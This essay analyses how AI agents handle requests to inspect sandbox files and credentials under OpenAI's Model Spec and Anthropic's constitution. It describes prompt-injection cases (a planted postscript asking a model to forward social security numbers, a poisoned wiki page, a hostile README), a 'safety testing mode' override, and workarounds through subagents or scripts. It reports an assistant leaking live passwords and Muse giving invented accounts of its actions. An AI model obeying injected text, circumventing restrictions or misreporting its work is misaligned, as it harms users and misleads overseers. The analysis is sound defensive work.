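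A drawback is that developers, who outrank users, can also override user-level defaults. In principle, a developer could now tell the model to upload diagnostic files without telling the user. Other rules, including those on privacy and deception, might still prevent this, but in 2025 the side-effects rule would also have been an obstacle.

OpenAI keeps a related rule at the root level: the model must treat its side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or a test. This is especially useful in sandboxes. A model in a bare Linux container with a generic user name might reasonably suspect a test and conclude that it doesn't matter what it deletes or sends, but users of commercial products work in containers that look much the same.

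Mowshowitz also found a new note in the 2026 edition telling the model not to circumvent restrictions or prohibitions "through delegation or indirect action". A sandbox gives the model many ways to do this. If a developer has told the model not to show users a pricing file, the model could launch a subagent to read and summarise the file, or write a script that copies it into the user's download folder without reading it. The 2025 edition already required subagents to respect the same scope, and its rule about the purpose of instructions also implied that such workarounds were wrong. The new note explicitly covers scripts and other workarounds, so the model can't justify them by saying that it never disclosed anything itself.

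It's less clear what counts as a restriction. An instruction from the developer surely does. A block on outbound network traffic probably does too, because somebody chose to put it there. A missing program or a full disk is usually an obstacle rather than a restriction, and a model that installed the missing program would be doing its job. Sometimes the model will have to work out which it has run into from only an error message.

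### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution covers many of the same topics as the Model Spec, but Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Anthropic explains its reasons at length and mostly asks Claude to use judgement. It also sets a short list of absolute prohibitions, none of which concerns ordinary requests to see files.

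Anthropic calls developers "operators" and asks Claude to treat their instructions like those of a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual or restrictive instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even when the operator hasn't given one. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. An instruction not to discuss the contents of a folder easily passes this test, because a business can have many ordinary reasons for it and the user loses little.

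Users get somewhat less trust by default, roughly that given to an adult member of the public. Like OpenAI, Anthropic tells its model to treat documents and tool results as information, not commands.

Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share information such as system prompts. Claude can also decline to reveal which company's model a product uses, if the operator prefers, but it may not deny being Claude. The constitution says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and this includes using technically true statements to create a false impression. Claude would violate this standard if it denied having a system prompt when it has one, or said a folder was empty when it had chosen not to show the contents.

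This standard also counts against evasive answers. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid being deliberately vague, and notes that openly declining to answer doesn't have to be vague. In its refund example, OpenAI accepts a customer service reply that changes the subject, which would be harder to defend under Anthropic's standard. A plain "I can't share my instructions" would be safer under both documents.

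Some protections for users apply whatever the operator wants. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. This protection matters most for a request about files. Claude should also give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, never claim to be human when someone sincerely asks, and refuse to take part in illegal acts against users, such as collecting their data without authorisation.

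Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Among other things, such a person stays within the scope of what they've been asked and authorised to do, and responsibly handles any information, tools and access they've been entrusted with. Anthropic has no close equivalent to OpenAI's detailed record of the scope of autonomy. A system administrator with access to every employee's files knows roughly how to apply Anthropic's standard, but it gives Claude less guidance on whether reading one more log file goes too far.

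### One configuration file under both documents

Suppose an online shop's assistant can run code, and a customer asks it to show a file named config.json. The developer's instructions cover orders and returns but don't mention files.

Under either document, the model can't pretend that the file doesn't exist or make up a technical reason for not opening it. If the file contains other customers' personal details, the model must not reveal them. If the developer's instructions allowed or forbade opening the file, even in one sentence, the model should normally follow them.

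Beyond this, the 2025 Spec supports two readings of whether the model should show a customer the developer's configuration file. On the narrow reading, the default of confidentiality covers the developer's messages, and a configuration file isn't a message. No instruction forbids showing the file, and the model may not refuse without a rule, so it should give the customer the file. On the broader reading, the file is another place where the developer writes down how the product should work, so the model should protect it as it would the same words in a prompt. The recipe app example gives the broader reading some extra support, because a shop's customers don't come to inspect its settings.

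The broader reading is better, but only for some of the file's contents. If the file contains the rules for refunds, it would make no sense for the model to keep them confidential in the prompt but reveal them from the disk. If it contains the Python version and a time limit, OpenAI's example suggests that the model should answer. The model may therefore have to read the file to tell which case applies, and can then share the harmless parts.

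Anthropic's text leads to a similar result in fewer steps. When an operator's prompt doesn't address a situation, Claude should lean towards helping within the spirit of the prompt and consider what the operator would most plausibly want. Most shops would be happy for a customer to learn why an upload failed, but less happy for the customer to receive the whole file. Claude could give the upload limit and say that it won't display the rest of the file.

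OpenAI presumes that a developer's messages are confidential, while Anthropic presumes that Claude should help. This difference could affect close cases, such as an unlabelled file of dull internal settings. A model following the broader reading of the Spec would share the file only if doing so were clearly appropriate, while Claude would withhold it only if it had some reason to think that the shop would mind. Anthropic also reminds Claude that an unhelpful answer has downsides and is never automatically the safe choice. OpenAI makes a similar point by restricting the grounds for refusal.

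The answer changes under both documents when the same request comes up in a coding product. Reading configuration files is a normal part of programming, the user probably owns the file, and the developer built the product for this kind of work. If the developer hasn't addressed such requests, the model can therefore generally treat them as allowed. Refusing would go against the purpose of its instructions as much as printing the refund rules would for a shop assistant.

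Neither company gives an example between these extremes. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 Spec is that many of its added examples have answers too obvious to help the model learn how to handle difficult cases. The older examples about refunds and the Python tool have the same weakness. Hardly anyone would publish the refund rules or hide the time limit, but the files on a real disk include the names of internal services, half-finished features and the addresses of test servers. Two careful people could disagree about whether a shop would mind a customer seeing those, and two copies of the same model might also reach different answers.

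## Deciding whether to run the check

The general rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish imply four questions about a request to inspect the sandbox: who is really asking, whose environment it is, whose information the files hold, and where the result will go. It makes sense to start with the first, because if the request is an instruction that a stranger put in a web page, the model doesn't need to consider the others. The answers are often obvious. When a user asks which version of Python is running, the model should just check, because the version number is harmless on almost any computer.

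Other requests are harder because the model has so little information. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction. The model rarely knows the user's full situation, what will happen to its output, or which safeguards exist outside it, so it often has to act on partial evidence and consider which mistake would do more damage.

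### Who is really asking

Every message in an OpenAI model's context has a role, such as developer, user or tool. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec states that the application sets this role, so words inside a message can't change it.

The role doesn't always show who wrote the text, though. OpenAI also uses the user role as a catch-all for data it wants to give the model, and users paste in text that other people wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting an instruction in a document, web page or tool result that a model is likely to read while working for somebody else. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in one sequence of tokens, and both may be polite instructions in ordinary English. If the model mistakes the attacker's text for the user's wishes, it uses the user's access to do what the attacker wants.

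In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article of productivity tips and asks for an email summarising it for their team. The article has five ordinary tips, followed by a postscript with instructions to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The user didn't put the article in quotation marks, so going by the role alone, the postscript would count as the user's own request. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary, point out the postscript, and ask whether the user intended it or whether it is malicious text that came with the article. The model sends nothing unless the user asks again.

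In another example, the user says the IT department has new procedures and asks the model to follow the instructions on a company wiki page. An attacker has altered the page to include, among ordinary security advice, instructions to turn off two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and give outside accounts administrative access. The user's request allows the model to follow the page, but these steps would weaken the security of the accounts the user wanted to protect. OpenAI wants the model to describe the suspicious steps and ask for confirmation before it changes anything. This only helps if the user then checks with the IT department, and a user in a hurry may confirm without checking.

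Documents can still guide the model's work. OpenAI clarified in its October 2025 release notes that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A coding agent could hardly work without following some of the instructions it finds in files. If a user asks it to set up a project, and the first step in the README is to check the Python version, the agent should check it.

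Suppose the README also includes a request to list all the environment variables in a public bug report. If the user asked to see the same list on their own machine, the agent would probably show it, since the user would know about the request and could accept a risk to their own information. But the README's author may have no right to that information, and the user may never find out that it left the machine. The request is also suspicious because setting up a project doesn't require strangers to see its passwords. So the agent should leave the list out of the report and tell the user about the request.

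The model can't see who is at the keyboard, so somebody using a stolen account looks like the account's owner. The conversation can also mislead it, because OpenAI lets developers include "assistant" messages that the model never generated. An earlier message in which the assistant agreed to hand over files is therefore weak evidence that anyone approved sharing them.

If the model mistakes a genuine request for an injection, the user usually loses a few seconds confirming it, whereas following an injection can expose every social security number in a mailbox. But a model that asked about everything would be tiresome, and OpenAI asks for confirmation only before actions that could cause harm.

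OpenAI has given this threat more prominence. Mowshowitz found that the 2026 edition of the Spec makes manipulation by third parties one of its three main risk categories. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find further weaknesses. Developers shouldn't rely on the model alone, however good it gets. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (alokrm, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a support ticket. The ticket can't give the assistant permission to send email, and if the model is fooled into trying, the application should block the attempt.

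### Whose environment it is

A Linux container looks much the same wherever it runs. OpenAI's Agents API, released as a public beta in September 2026, lets developers run agents in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts or connect a sandbox from their own infrastructure, according to OpenAI's release notes, *リリースノート* (2026). A directory listing could therefore come from a disposable machine or from one beside a company's other servers, and the model may not be able to tell which by inspecting its environment.

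The developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are usually better evidence, because they show what the product is for. For example, a model in a coding app can reasonably assume that the user is allowed to see the project's files.

Earlier conversations can help too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the 2026 Spec, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as using the context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. For example, a model may remember that a user runs it on their own laptop, but that is weak evidence about today's session if the user has opened a shared server at work.

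In some products, it is hard to say where the environment ends. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps their user connects. The computer might contain little of interest, while the connected mailbox contains years of emails from other people. If a user asks such an agent to "show me everything you can access", listing the disk would be incomplete, but exporting everything in the connected apps would probably be far more than the user meant.

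If the model mistakes a developer's sandbox for the user's own machine, it may reveal files that the developer wanted kept private. If it makes the reverse mistake, it refuses to show users their own files, which protects nobody. A single disclosure usually does more harm than a single refusal. But nearly every user of a coding tool has a right to see the files, so a model that refuses whenever it is unsure would mostly block legitimate requests and rarely prevent a leak. A model that can't tell whose machine it is on can still do what would be acceptable in either case, which is to list the folder that holds the user's uploads and say that it has left out the rest.

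### Whose information the files hold

The owner of a computer doesn't necessarily own all the information on it. An accountant's laptop holds clients' tax returns, and a developer's sandbox holds whatever its users upload. The people this information belongs to are usually absent from the conversation, so they can't object if the assistant discloses it.

File names and locations offer some evidence of what a file is and where it came from. A spreadsheet in the upload folder probably came from the user, and a file of Python code in a system folder is probably public software. The model can see names and locations in a listing before any file contents enter its context. It can then read a small part of a file, such as the column headings of a table, to see whether the rows describe the user's own sales or a few thousand named customers. It still can't tell whether a string is a working credential,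 or whether a company would mind people knowing the name of one of its servers.

People disagree about how sensitive this last kind of information is. LatticeFlow's *System Information Disclosure* describes safety tests for AI assistants. In one test conversation, an error message reveals the name of an internal service for handling orders and the path that programs use to look up orders. LatticeFlow gives this a score of zero because an attacker learns how the system is built without trying to extract anything. An assistant that declines to list its tools and their addresses gets a score of one. In the 2025 Spec, by contrast, OpenAI allows a model to tell users about its Python tool and the tool's time limit.

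These standards mostly suit different products. A shop's customer has no use for the name of the order service, so the assistant can leave it out and explain that the lookup failed. A programmer repairing the order service needs that name, and an agent that removed it from the error message would make the fault harder to find. LatticeFlow's standard is therefore sensible for a customer service assistant but poor for a coding agent. Its example also shows that, even when the user hasn't asked for any files, an assistant that repeats an error message word for word can disclose as much as one that opens a configuration file.

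When files might hold another person's information, revealing it is usually a worse mistake than withholding a file that belongs to the user. A disclosure can't be undone, but a user who is wrongly refused can explain that the file is theirs and ask again. The model shouldn't refuse everything because one file is sensitive, though. If a folder holds the user's spreadsheet and somebody else's medical records, the model can still share the spreadsheet.

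### Where the result will go

Most results go into the chat. Others become a download, a file in a connected storage account, or a message to another person, and each needs a separate decision.

Sending data can be hard to recognise. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user gives the model their income and social security number to find out whether they qualify for a tax credit. While searching, the model finds a web page that offers instant verification at an address that contains both numbers. Opening that address would send the numbers to whoever runs the site, even though it looks like reading a page. OpenAI wants the model to keep searching for legitimate sources and answer from those. Similarly, a model that looks up an error message online may send out file names or customer details in the message.

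The model can judge a destination partly by whether it makes sense for the task. OpenAI tells the model to consider the trustworthiness of both the tool and the particular address or person receiving the data, since even a reputable tool can send data to an unreliable place. A request for more data than the task requires is a warning sign, such as a support site requesting a copy of the disk when the user wants help with one failed import.

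The model usually can't find out who controls an unfamiliar address. Even a chat reply may reach people other than the user who asked. OpenAI acknowledges that a model behind a developer's application doesn't know how its messages relate to what the end user sees. The developer might show the reply to one person or post it in a channel that the whole company reads.

Sending something to the wrong place is nearly always worse than a delay. A model can choose reversible steps without refusing, as in OpenAI's example of a user who asks it to clean up a cluttered mailbox by deleting old promotional emails and unsubscribing from newsletters. The model offers to archive the emails instead, so the user can get them back, and to show a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing. A model asked to send an archive of files could likewise put it in the download folder first, say what is in it, and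 wait for the user to confirm the address.

Some companies add a check outside the model. For dots, OpenAI advertises one that runs before the agent acts. alokrm recommends that developers tie each approval to the exact operation that will run, including its destination. Otherwise, a user might approve a harmless upload and the agent might send a different file, or send the approved file somewhere else.

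### Six requests

Suppose a small company has built a data analysis assistant that runs in a hosted sandbox. A user has signed in and uploaded a spreadsheet, and types each of the requests below. The developer's instructions don't mention files, apart from telling the model to consult some reference files when it answers questions. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published answers for this exact case, but their rules support roughly these:

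| Request | Reasonable response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Installed package versions | Run the check and give the list | The packages are mostly public software, and the versions may explain an error. A mistake here would cost very little. |
| A listing of the user's upload folder | Run it and give the names, sizes and dates | The user supplied these files and may only want to know whether one arrived. |
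| All environment variables | Give the names, or the one harmless setting that the user needs, without printing every value | The developer or provider set them, and the model can't distinguish a working key from a placeholder. |
| The developer's reference files | Use them to answer questions, but don't hand over copies | The developer supplied them for the model's use, and they may contain information about other customers. |
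| The whole root filesystem as a download | Decline the full copy and offer the user's own files and the package list | The archive would mix harmless system files with the developer's files and possibly credentials. |
| The same archive, sent to an outside address | Decline to send it | The objections to the download still apply, and nobody could reliably get the archive back. |

People could reasonably disagree about some of these cases. A model that knew exactly which folders the developer had added could leave them out and give the user a copy of the rest, which would be mostly Ubuntu. But it often won't know this, and checking many thousands of files for one curious user is rarely worth the effort. The reference files are also a close call, but if they turn out to be a public price list, the model can clearly share it.

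The answer about environment variables changes if the assistant is a coding agent on the user's own laptop. The user probably set the variables and could print them alone, so a refusal would be silly. The remaining concern is that printing them would also send the values to the company that runs the model. Most people who ask this question want to know whether a particular variable is set, and the agent can check that without displaying its value. If the user understands that the company would receive the values and still wants the whole list, the agent should print it. OpenAI lets the model push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but wants it to respect the user's final decision.

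The root filesystem is different on a personal cloud computer such as the one that runs Muse. Meta has announced that users may see and export the files on it, so a model that knows this policy should make the archive. It should mention that the archive is large and contains key files, because few users would expect that. Sending the archive to the user's own connected storage, as James asked Muse to do, is reasonable. If the destination is an address the user has never mentioned before, the model should check with the user first. If the request to export the files came from an email the model was reading, it shouldn't send anything, even though it could carry out the same request from its user.

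### "The user could get it anyway"

If users can run the same code as the model, with the same access, they can list a sandbox's files themselves, so a refusal protects nothing and wastes their time. This is a good reason to run the check in ChatGPT's temporary sandbox, where OpenAI expects people to look around. It doesn't apply to the many products where users lack that ability.

A shop's customer, for example, can only type messages. The model decides which commands to run, so if it declines to open a file, the customer doesn't see it. The customer could ask for a program that prints the file, but the model would still have to decide whether to run the program. A persistent customer may eventually find wording that works, so the developer should never have put the file within the model's reach. But the model has to work with the product as it is, and the people whose details are in the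 file are better off if it declines.

The argument also applies only to people with access to the sandbox. Someone who writes a malicious web page can run code there only by getting the model to do it. So refusing a request that comes from the page can prevent the theft, even if the user could easily have printed the same files.

OpenAI believes in defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that a failure in one doesn't expose everything. But as OpenAI also points out, the model rarely knows what the other layers are, so it can't rely on them to protect secrets. In a product it knows nothing about, it can't assume that somebody removed the keys before the session began.

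If the user really can get everything in the environment, a warning is more useful than a refusal. A person who downloads an archive of their own machine could have made it themselves, but they may not realise that it contains keys and may pass it on to a colleague. The model can tell them about the keys before they share it.

### "I'm debugging"

Users often say why they want something, and the model usually can't check whether it's true. Ignoring all such explanations would be simple, and LatticeFlow provides some support for this, since its tests flag as a failure a conversation in which a user who claims to be a developer gets the assistant to reveal the names of its tools. OpenAI doesn't let a stated purpose override its firmest rules either. In one of its examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which the model should ignore all safety policies, and the model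 is still supposed to refuse a request that those rules prohibit.

But for most requests, it doesn't matter whether the user's explanation is true. Someone who lies about debugging to get a list of Python packages gains almost nothing, and other customers' records should stay private even if the user is honest. OpenAI also tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and most people who say they are debugging probably are.

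A user's explanation is most useful for working out what they need. Someone whose script can't find a library needs the version of that library and perhaps the folder where Python looks for it. If they ask for SSH keys, the request no longer fits the explanation, and the model has a reason to be more careful. A real error message earlier in the conversation makes the explanation more believable, although a user could fake that too.

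A user's stated purpose can reasonably decide cases between these extremes, such as a request for the name of a test server or a setting in an unlabelled file. If little harm would result from the user's claim being false, the model can take their word for it, much as Anthropic asks Claude to do with developers' unexplained instructions. A liar could still collect many details over a long conversation, each seemingly harmless by itself, so the model should also consider what it has already revealed.

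This approach will sometimes turn away an honest developer testing their own product through the customer's chat window. The developer can fix that fairly easily by adding a line to the developer message that allows the model to show its configuration during testing, which a customer who only claims to be the developer can't do.

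## Helping with debugging and reporting the result truthfully

Code that works on one computer often fails on another, and the reason may not be visible in the code. A script may need a package that isn't installed, or look for a file in a folder that exists only on its author's laptop. A model that can run commands can check for such problems, usually within seconds, instead of having to guess from the code alone.

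Some of these faults are hard to recognise from the error alone. When a disk fills up, a program may leave a half-written file, and the next program then reports that the file is damaged. One command that prints the free space would reveal the cause. Version conflicts can be just as confusing, because the package is installed but won't load. Cheng and colleagues recorded a model that installed a chemistry toolkit called RDKit but couldn't load it because it conflicted with the installed version of NumPy. The model installed Java and a different chemistry tool instead. This was a good way to answer a chemistry question, but a user who had asked why RDKit wouldn't load would still need to know about the NumPy conflict, and might not want Java on their machine.

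Users can also mistake blocked network access for a different problem. Programs in ChatGPT's container can't make outbound requests, but Willison found that the package installers for Python and JavaScript still work because OpenAI routes them through a proxy. A user might therefore install a package, watch their script fail to fetch exchange rates, and conclude that the exchange-rate site is down. A model that has checked can explain that the sandbox blocks the request and that editing the script won't help.

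### Finding out what a product can do

People also inspect an environment to find out what the product can do, especially when the company hasn't documented it. In January 2026, Willison asked ChatGPT about air quality in Los Angeles over 20 years and noticed an unfamiliar tool, container.download, in the summary of the model's reasoning. When he asked about it, ChatGPT replied that the tool fetches a file from a public web address and saves it in the container.

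This answer could have been made up, so Willison tested it. He had ChatGPT download a file from a server that kept logs, and the request appeared in them. He also got ChatGPT to run small programs in ten languages besides Python, including Ruby, Go and Swift, though not Rust. He then repeated some of the experiments in a free account, in case he had been using a preview that most users didn't have. He couldn't find OpenAI documentation for any of these features.

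Willison also asked ChatGPT to explore its environment and work out how packages could install without internet access. ChatGPT wrote a report listing the environment variables that point the installers to the proxy. The version he published has asterisks in place of the password. This is about the right amount of detail, since the names and addresses explain how the installation works without the password.

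Some of the variables mentioned Rust and Docker, a program for running containers, although the container had neither. Willison thought these variables might be a clue to future features, but he didn't present this as a finding. A model that reports on its own environment should be equally careful. It can state that a setting mentions Rust and that Rust isn't installed, but it can only guess at OpenAI's plans.

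### What models gain from using the environment

Cheng and colleagues measured how much free use of a computer helps a model. They gave seven models problems in six areas other than programming. Each model answered once with text alone and once with a sandbox that contained Python and some scientific libraries. The system prompt told the models that the sandbox was safe and isolated and encouraged them to explore. None of the models had extra training for this comparison.

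Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons. The table gives the largest changes in each area, in percentage points.

| Area | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +15.5 (Qwen3-Coder) | −13.5 (Qwen3-4B) |
| Physics | +7.6 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | None |
| Chemistry | +14.4 (MiniMax-M2) | −7.1 (Qwen3-4B) |
| Biomedicine | +3.8 (Qwen3-Coder) | −6.8 (GPT-5) |
| Long documents | +6.2 (MiniMax-M2) | −0.7 (Qwen3-Coder) |
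| Following instructions | +14.4 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | −11.7 (MiniMax-M2) |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models consistently benefit, but this slightly overstates their results, since only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved in all six areas. The weakest model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 23.7 turns, nearly twice the others' average of 12.6, but used them much less productively. Cheng and colleagues describe this as wandering. All seven models date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

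These results are a good reason to let a model use its environment, but they don't show that it should read everything there. The sandbox held no passwords or other people's files, so careless reading did no harm. The models that did well with long documents also read selectively. In one example, a model with several long industry reports listed the files, searched them for a keyword, and opened about 40 lines around a match. Keeping documents on disk instead of in the prompt cut token use by up to a factor of eight.

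### A debugging session, from narrow to wide

Suppose a programmer runs a coding agent on her own laptop. Her invoice script worked last week but now fails, and she pastes in an error showing that Python can't find pandas, a library for working with tables.

The agent can tell from the error, without running a command, that the script stopped while loading pandas and hadn't opened any files. So there is no reason yet to look at her invoices or settings. The narrowest useful check is to find out which copy of Python the script uses and whether that copy has pandas. The agent finds two copies of Python on the laptop. A recent update made the newer one the default, and it doesn't have pandas. The agent tells her this and offers to install pandas there or run the script with the older copy. It doesn't list the other packages, which would be harmless but wouldn't help.

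She chooses to install pandas. The script now gets further but stops because it can't find settings.toml. The agent reads the few lines of the script that build the file's path, then lists the folder they point to. The folder contains an example settings file with dummy values, but not the real one. The agent searches the rest of the project for that one file name and finds the file in the folder above. Its date matches the day she remembers tidying the project. So far, the agent has used only names and dates, and hasn't opened the settings file.

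The script needs one thing from this file, a key for an exchange-rate service. The agent can write a short program that checks whether the key is there and prints only "present" or "missing". The program has to read the file, but only that one word enters the model's context and goes to the provider's servers. If the service later rejects the key, the agent can check in the same way for a stray space at the end. Displaying the key would rarely help further, because a model can't tell by looking at a key whether it has expired. The programmer can check that on the service's website.

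A good final report would be short: "The script failed for two reasons. Your default Python didn't have pandas, so I installed it. The script also expects settings.toml in the config folder, but the file is one level up. I checked that it contains an exchange-rate key, but I didn't display the key or read your other settings." The last sentence also helps with debugging, because if the script fails again, the user knows the agent hasn't ruled out a mistake elsewhere in the file.

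If the agent hadn't found the file in the project, the next place to look would be her home folder, which contains far more that is unrelated to invoices. It would be easier to ask her where the file is. An agent working overnight can't get a quick answer, but it can leave her the question with a list of what it has already ruled out.

Working this way takes another turn for each check. An experienced engineer in a hurry might instead print everything and look through it. Occasionally that is faster, for example when two settings conflict and nobody would have thought to compare them. In such cases, the agent can widen the search in stages, first listing the names of all the settings and then reading the values of those that seem relevant and aren't secret.

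### When a missing file led to exposed passwords

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'* that a coding assistant with a similar problem handled it much worse. During a routine code review, it couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. The assistant admitted that it had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions and had leaked tokens for human resources systems as well as live passwords.

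The source of the underlying account is less clear. TechRadar, which published the article, tagged it with the names of NordLayer, a security vendor, and NordLayer AI Scout, a product. If the account came from NordLayer, it deserves some caution, because a security vendor benefits when companies worry about leaks. The assistant's confession is also weak evidence by itself, since models sometimes invent accounts of what they did. A record of the commands it ran would be much better evidence.

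Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a plausible mistake in which an agent that needs a key's name opens the project's settings file, which also contains the key. The live key is then in the model's context, and the agent may copy it into a test or published code. In the invoice example, the agent could have found the key's name in the script or the example settings file without exposing the key.

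Docker, which makes container software, also cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the overall rate on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The finding doesn't show how many of the leaks began with an agent reading a settings file. People who use agents may also differ from other programmers in ways that affect the rate.

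A file that looks harmless can contain a password. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and asks not to be prompted again, the agent saves the command in a settings file, along with any password in it. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). An agent that opened such a file to see why it kept asking for permission could easily come across a working password.

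The ten sessions in Udinmwen's report also suggest that an agent that starts each session afresh may apologise for an action in one session and repeat it in a later one. Adding a rule against reading whole settings files to the agent's standing instructions makes a repeat less likely.

### False denials and invented accounts

A careful check is of little use if the model misreports the result. A common mistake is to deny an ability the model has. In 2023, GPT-4 told someone testing Code Interpreter that it couldn't run system commands. The tool accepted only Python at the time, but Willison notes that Python code could run shell commands through a standard module. If OpenAI had told GPT-4 not to run them, GPT-4 should have said so. The user could then have asked why or changed the request instead of looking for another tool.

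Models can make this mistake without intending to mislead. A model's training data may be older than the product it runs in, and Willison found that OpenAI had greatly expanded ChatGPT's container without documenting the change. If a model is unsure whether it can run something, it can usually try a harmless example first, unless someone has told it not to.

The opposite mistake is to claim to have run a check that never happened. Willison recommends opening ChatGPT's Activity panel, which shows the commands it ran and their output. He writes that ChatGPT might claim in the main window to have run a command, but it can't fake those logs.

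One of his logs also includes a truthful summary that leaves out a failed step. He asked ChatGPT to install an entertaining JavaScript package and demonstrate it, and ChatGPT chose one that draws a talking cow. In the chat, it said it had installed the package and run a small script. The panel shows that the folder of installed packages was missing after the first attempt, so ChatGPT looked into it and ran the installation again, which added 41 packages. Leaving this out didn't matter for a demonstration, but if a user had asked why installations kept failing, the failed first attempt would have been the most useful part of the log.

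A model's account is harder to check when the user has no log to compare it with. In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had read his private messages without permission. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) presented the claim as fact and added that Muse uploaded messages even when users told it not to. A headline on TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* accused Muse of lying about what it was doing. Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent.

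The developer Reece (2026) tested the claim in *Muse privacy and trust*. He added code to his own Mac app to read the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. macOS blocked it, as it does any app to which the user hasn't granted Full Disk Access. He then tried to reach the database through another app that had this access, and macOS displayed a permission request that he thought Aten would have noticed. Reece was fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission. He also concluded that Muse had hallucinated its first explanation, which was that it had read Aten's notifications.

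Reece's tests are good evidence about the database, but they don't cover every way to read a message. Two months later, Reuters worked with staff of the messaging app Signal and the AI Now Institute to see how Muse could read Signal messages. Constantin (2026) summarises the results in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*. On a Mac, Muse used Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools, which don't need access to a message database. On an Android phone, it read messages through its permission to see notifications. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

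Muse may therefore have seen Aten's messages in a way that Reece didn't test. macOS normally asks the user before it lets an app control or record the screen, so this could still be consistent with Meta's denial. A record of the tools Muse used in Aten's session would help settle the question. Without one, as Reece notes, it is very hard to reconstruct what happened, and Muse's invented explanation made it harder. "Lied" is probably too strong, because Muse may have generated a likely explanation without knowing the real one. It should have told Aten that it didn't know how it got the text.

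Inside Meta, the same uncertainty made it hard to investigate possible leaks. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes internal posts in which employees worried that Muse was mixing up accounts and exposing private data. In the posts that Constantin quotes, one employee received two bank balances in the middle of a chat about fishing weather. Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table for another employee, who described the exchange as "not my conversation". Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was showing people real data or making it up.

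Meta called these isolated incidents and said that many were hallucinations, which it had fixed. A member of its Superintelligence team had told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to invent messages in response. This could explain the bank balances and the coffee table, but not the access to Signal messages, which Reuters reproduced.

### Separating real output from a guess

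A language model writes a real package version and an invented one in the same way, so readers can't reliably tell from the wording whether an answer is true. A model's guesses about computers are also often right, because most Linux containers are similar and a model that has read about thousands of them can describe a typical one fairly accurately without running anything.

The one reliable test of a statement is whether the context contains a tool result that supports it. If it does, the model can quote the relevant line and name the command that produced it. If it doesn't, the model should run the check or say that it is guessing, as in "this kind of container usually has pandas, but I haven't checked". The same test applies to questions about earlier work, so if the original output is no longer in the context, the model should rerun the command instead of reciting a number from a summary.

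The model should also separate what it saw from what it concluded. For example, it may see that the disk has 40 MB free and conclude that the script failed because the disk is full. That conclusion may be wrong even if the observation is right. The model can test it by freeing some space, with the user's agreement, and running the script again.

The simplest way for users to check is to open the log, if the product has one, and read the command as well as its output. A command can print any text that the model puts in it, so "all tests passed" is little evidence that the tests ran if the command only printed those words. Without a log, the user can ask for something hard to guess and easy to verify, such as the exact size in bytes of a file they have just uploaded. Willison's server log was stronger evidence because it recorded ChatGPT's download on a machine that ChatGPT didn't control.

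### Declining part of a request

Many requests to inspect an environment include both things the model can show and things it shouldn't. The model can then do most of what the user asked, but it has to be careful how it describes the rest. "I couldn't find it", "I couldn't open it", "I won't show it" and "I didn't look" mean different things, and a user who is debugging will act differently on each.

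| What happened | Accurate wording | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model searched one folder and didn't find the file | "There's no settings.toml in the project folder. I haven't searched anywhere else." | "You don't have a settings file." |
| The operating system blocked access | "The file exists, but the system denied me permission to open it." | "The file seems to be damaged." |
| The model decided not to show some files | "These are your uploads. The folder also has files from the developer, which I've left out." | "That's everything in the folder." |
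| The model didn't check | "I haven't looked at the logs." | "There's nothing useful in the logs." |

Muse had already made a full copy of its files for James when it told The Verge's tester that it couldn't make one, so "couldn't" was probably the wrong word. The tester would have learned more from "I'm not going to make a full copy, but I can export the files you've created".

The model doesn't always have to name what it withholds. A file name can itself be confidential, for example if it includes another customer's name. The model can then say that it has left out some files without naming them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on honesty allow this, but they don't allow the model to claim that its list is complete.

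It also helps to mark where information has been left out. Suppose a user asks for a list of environment variables to find out why a program can't log in to a database. If the model deletes the line with the password, or leaves the value blank, the user will reasonably conclude that the password isn't set and try to fix the wrong problem. Printing the variable's name followed by asterisks, and explaining that the value is hidden, lets the user see that the password is set and look for the fault elsewhere.

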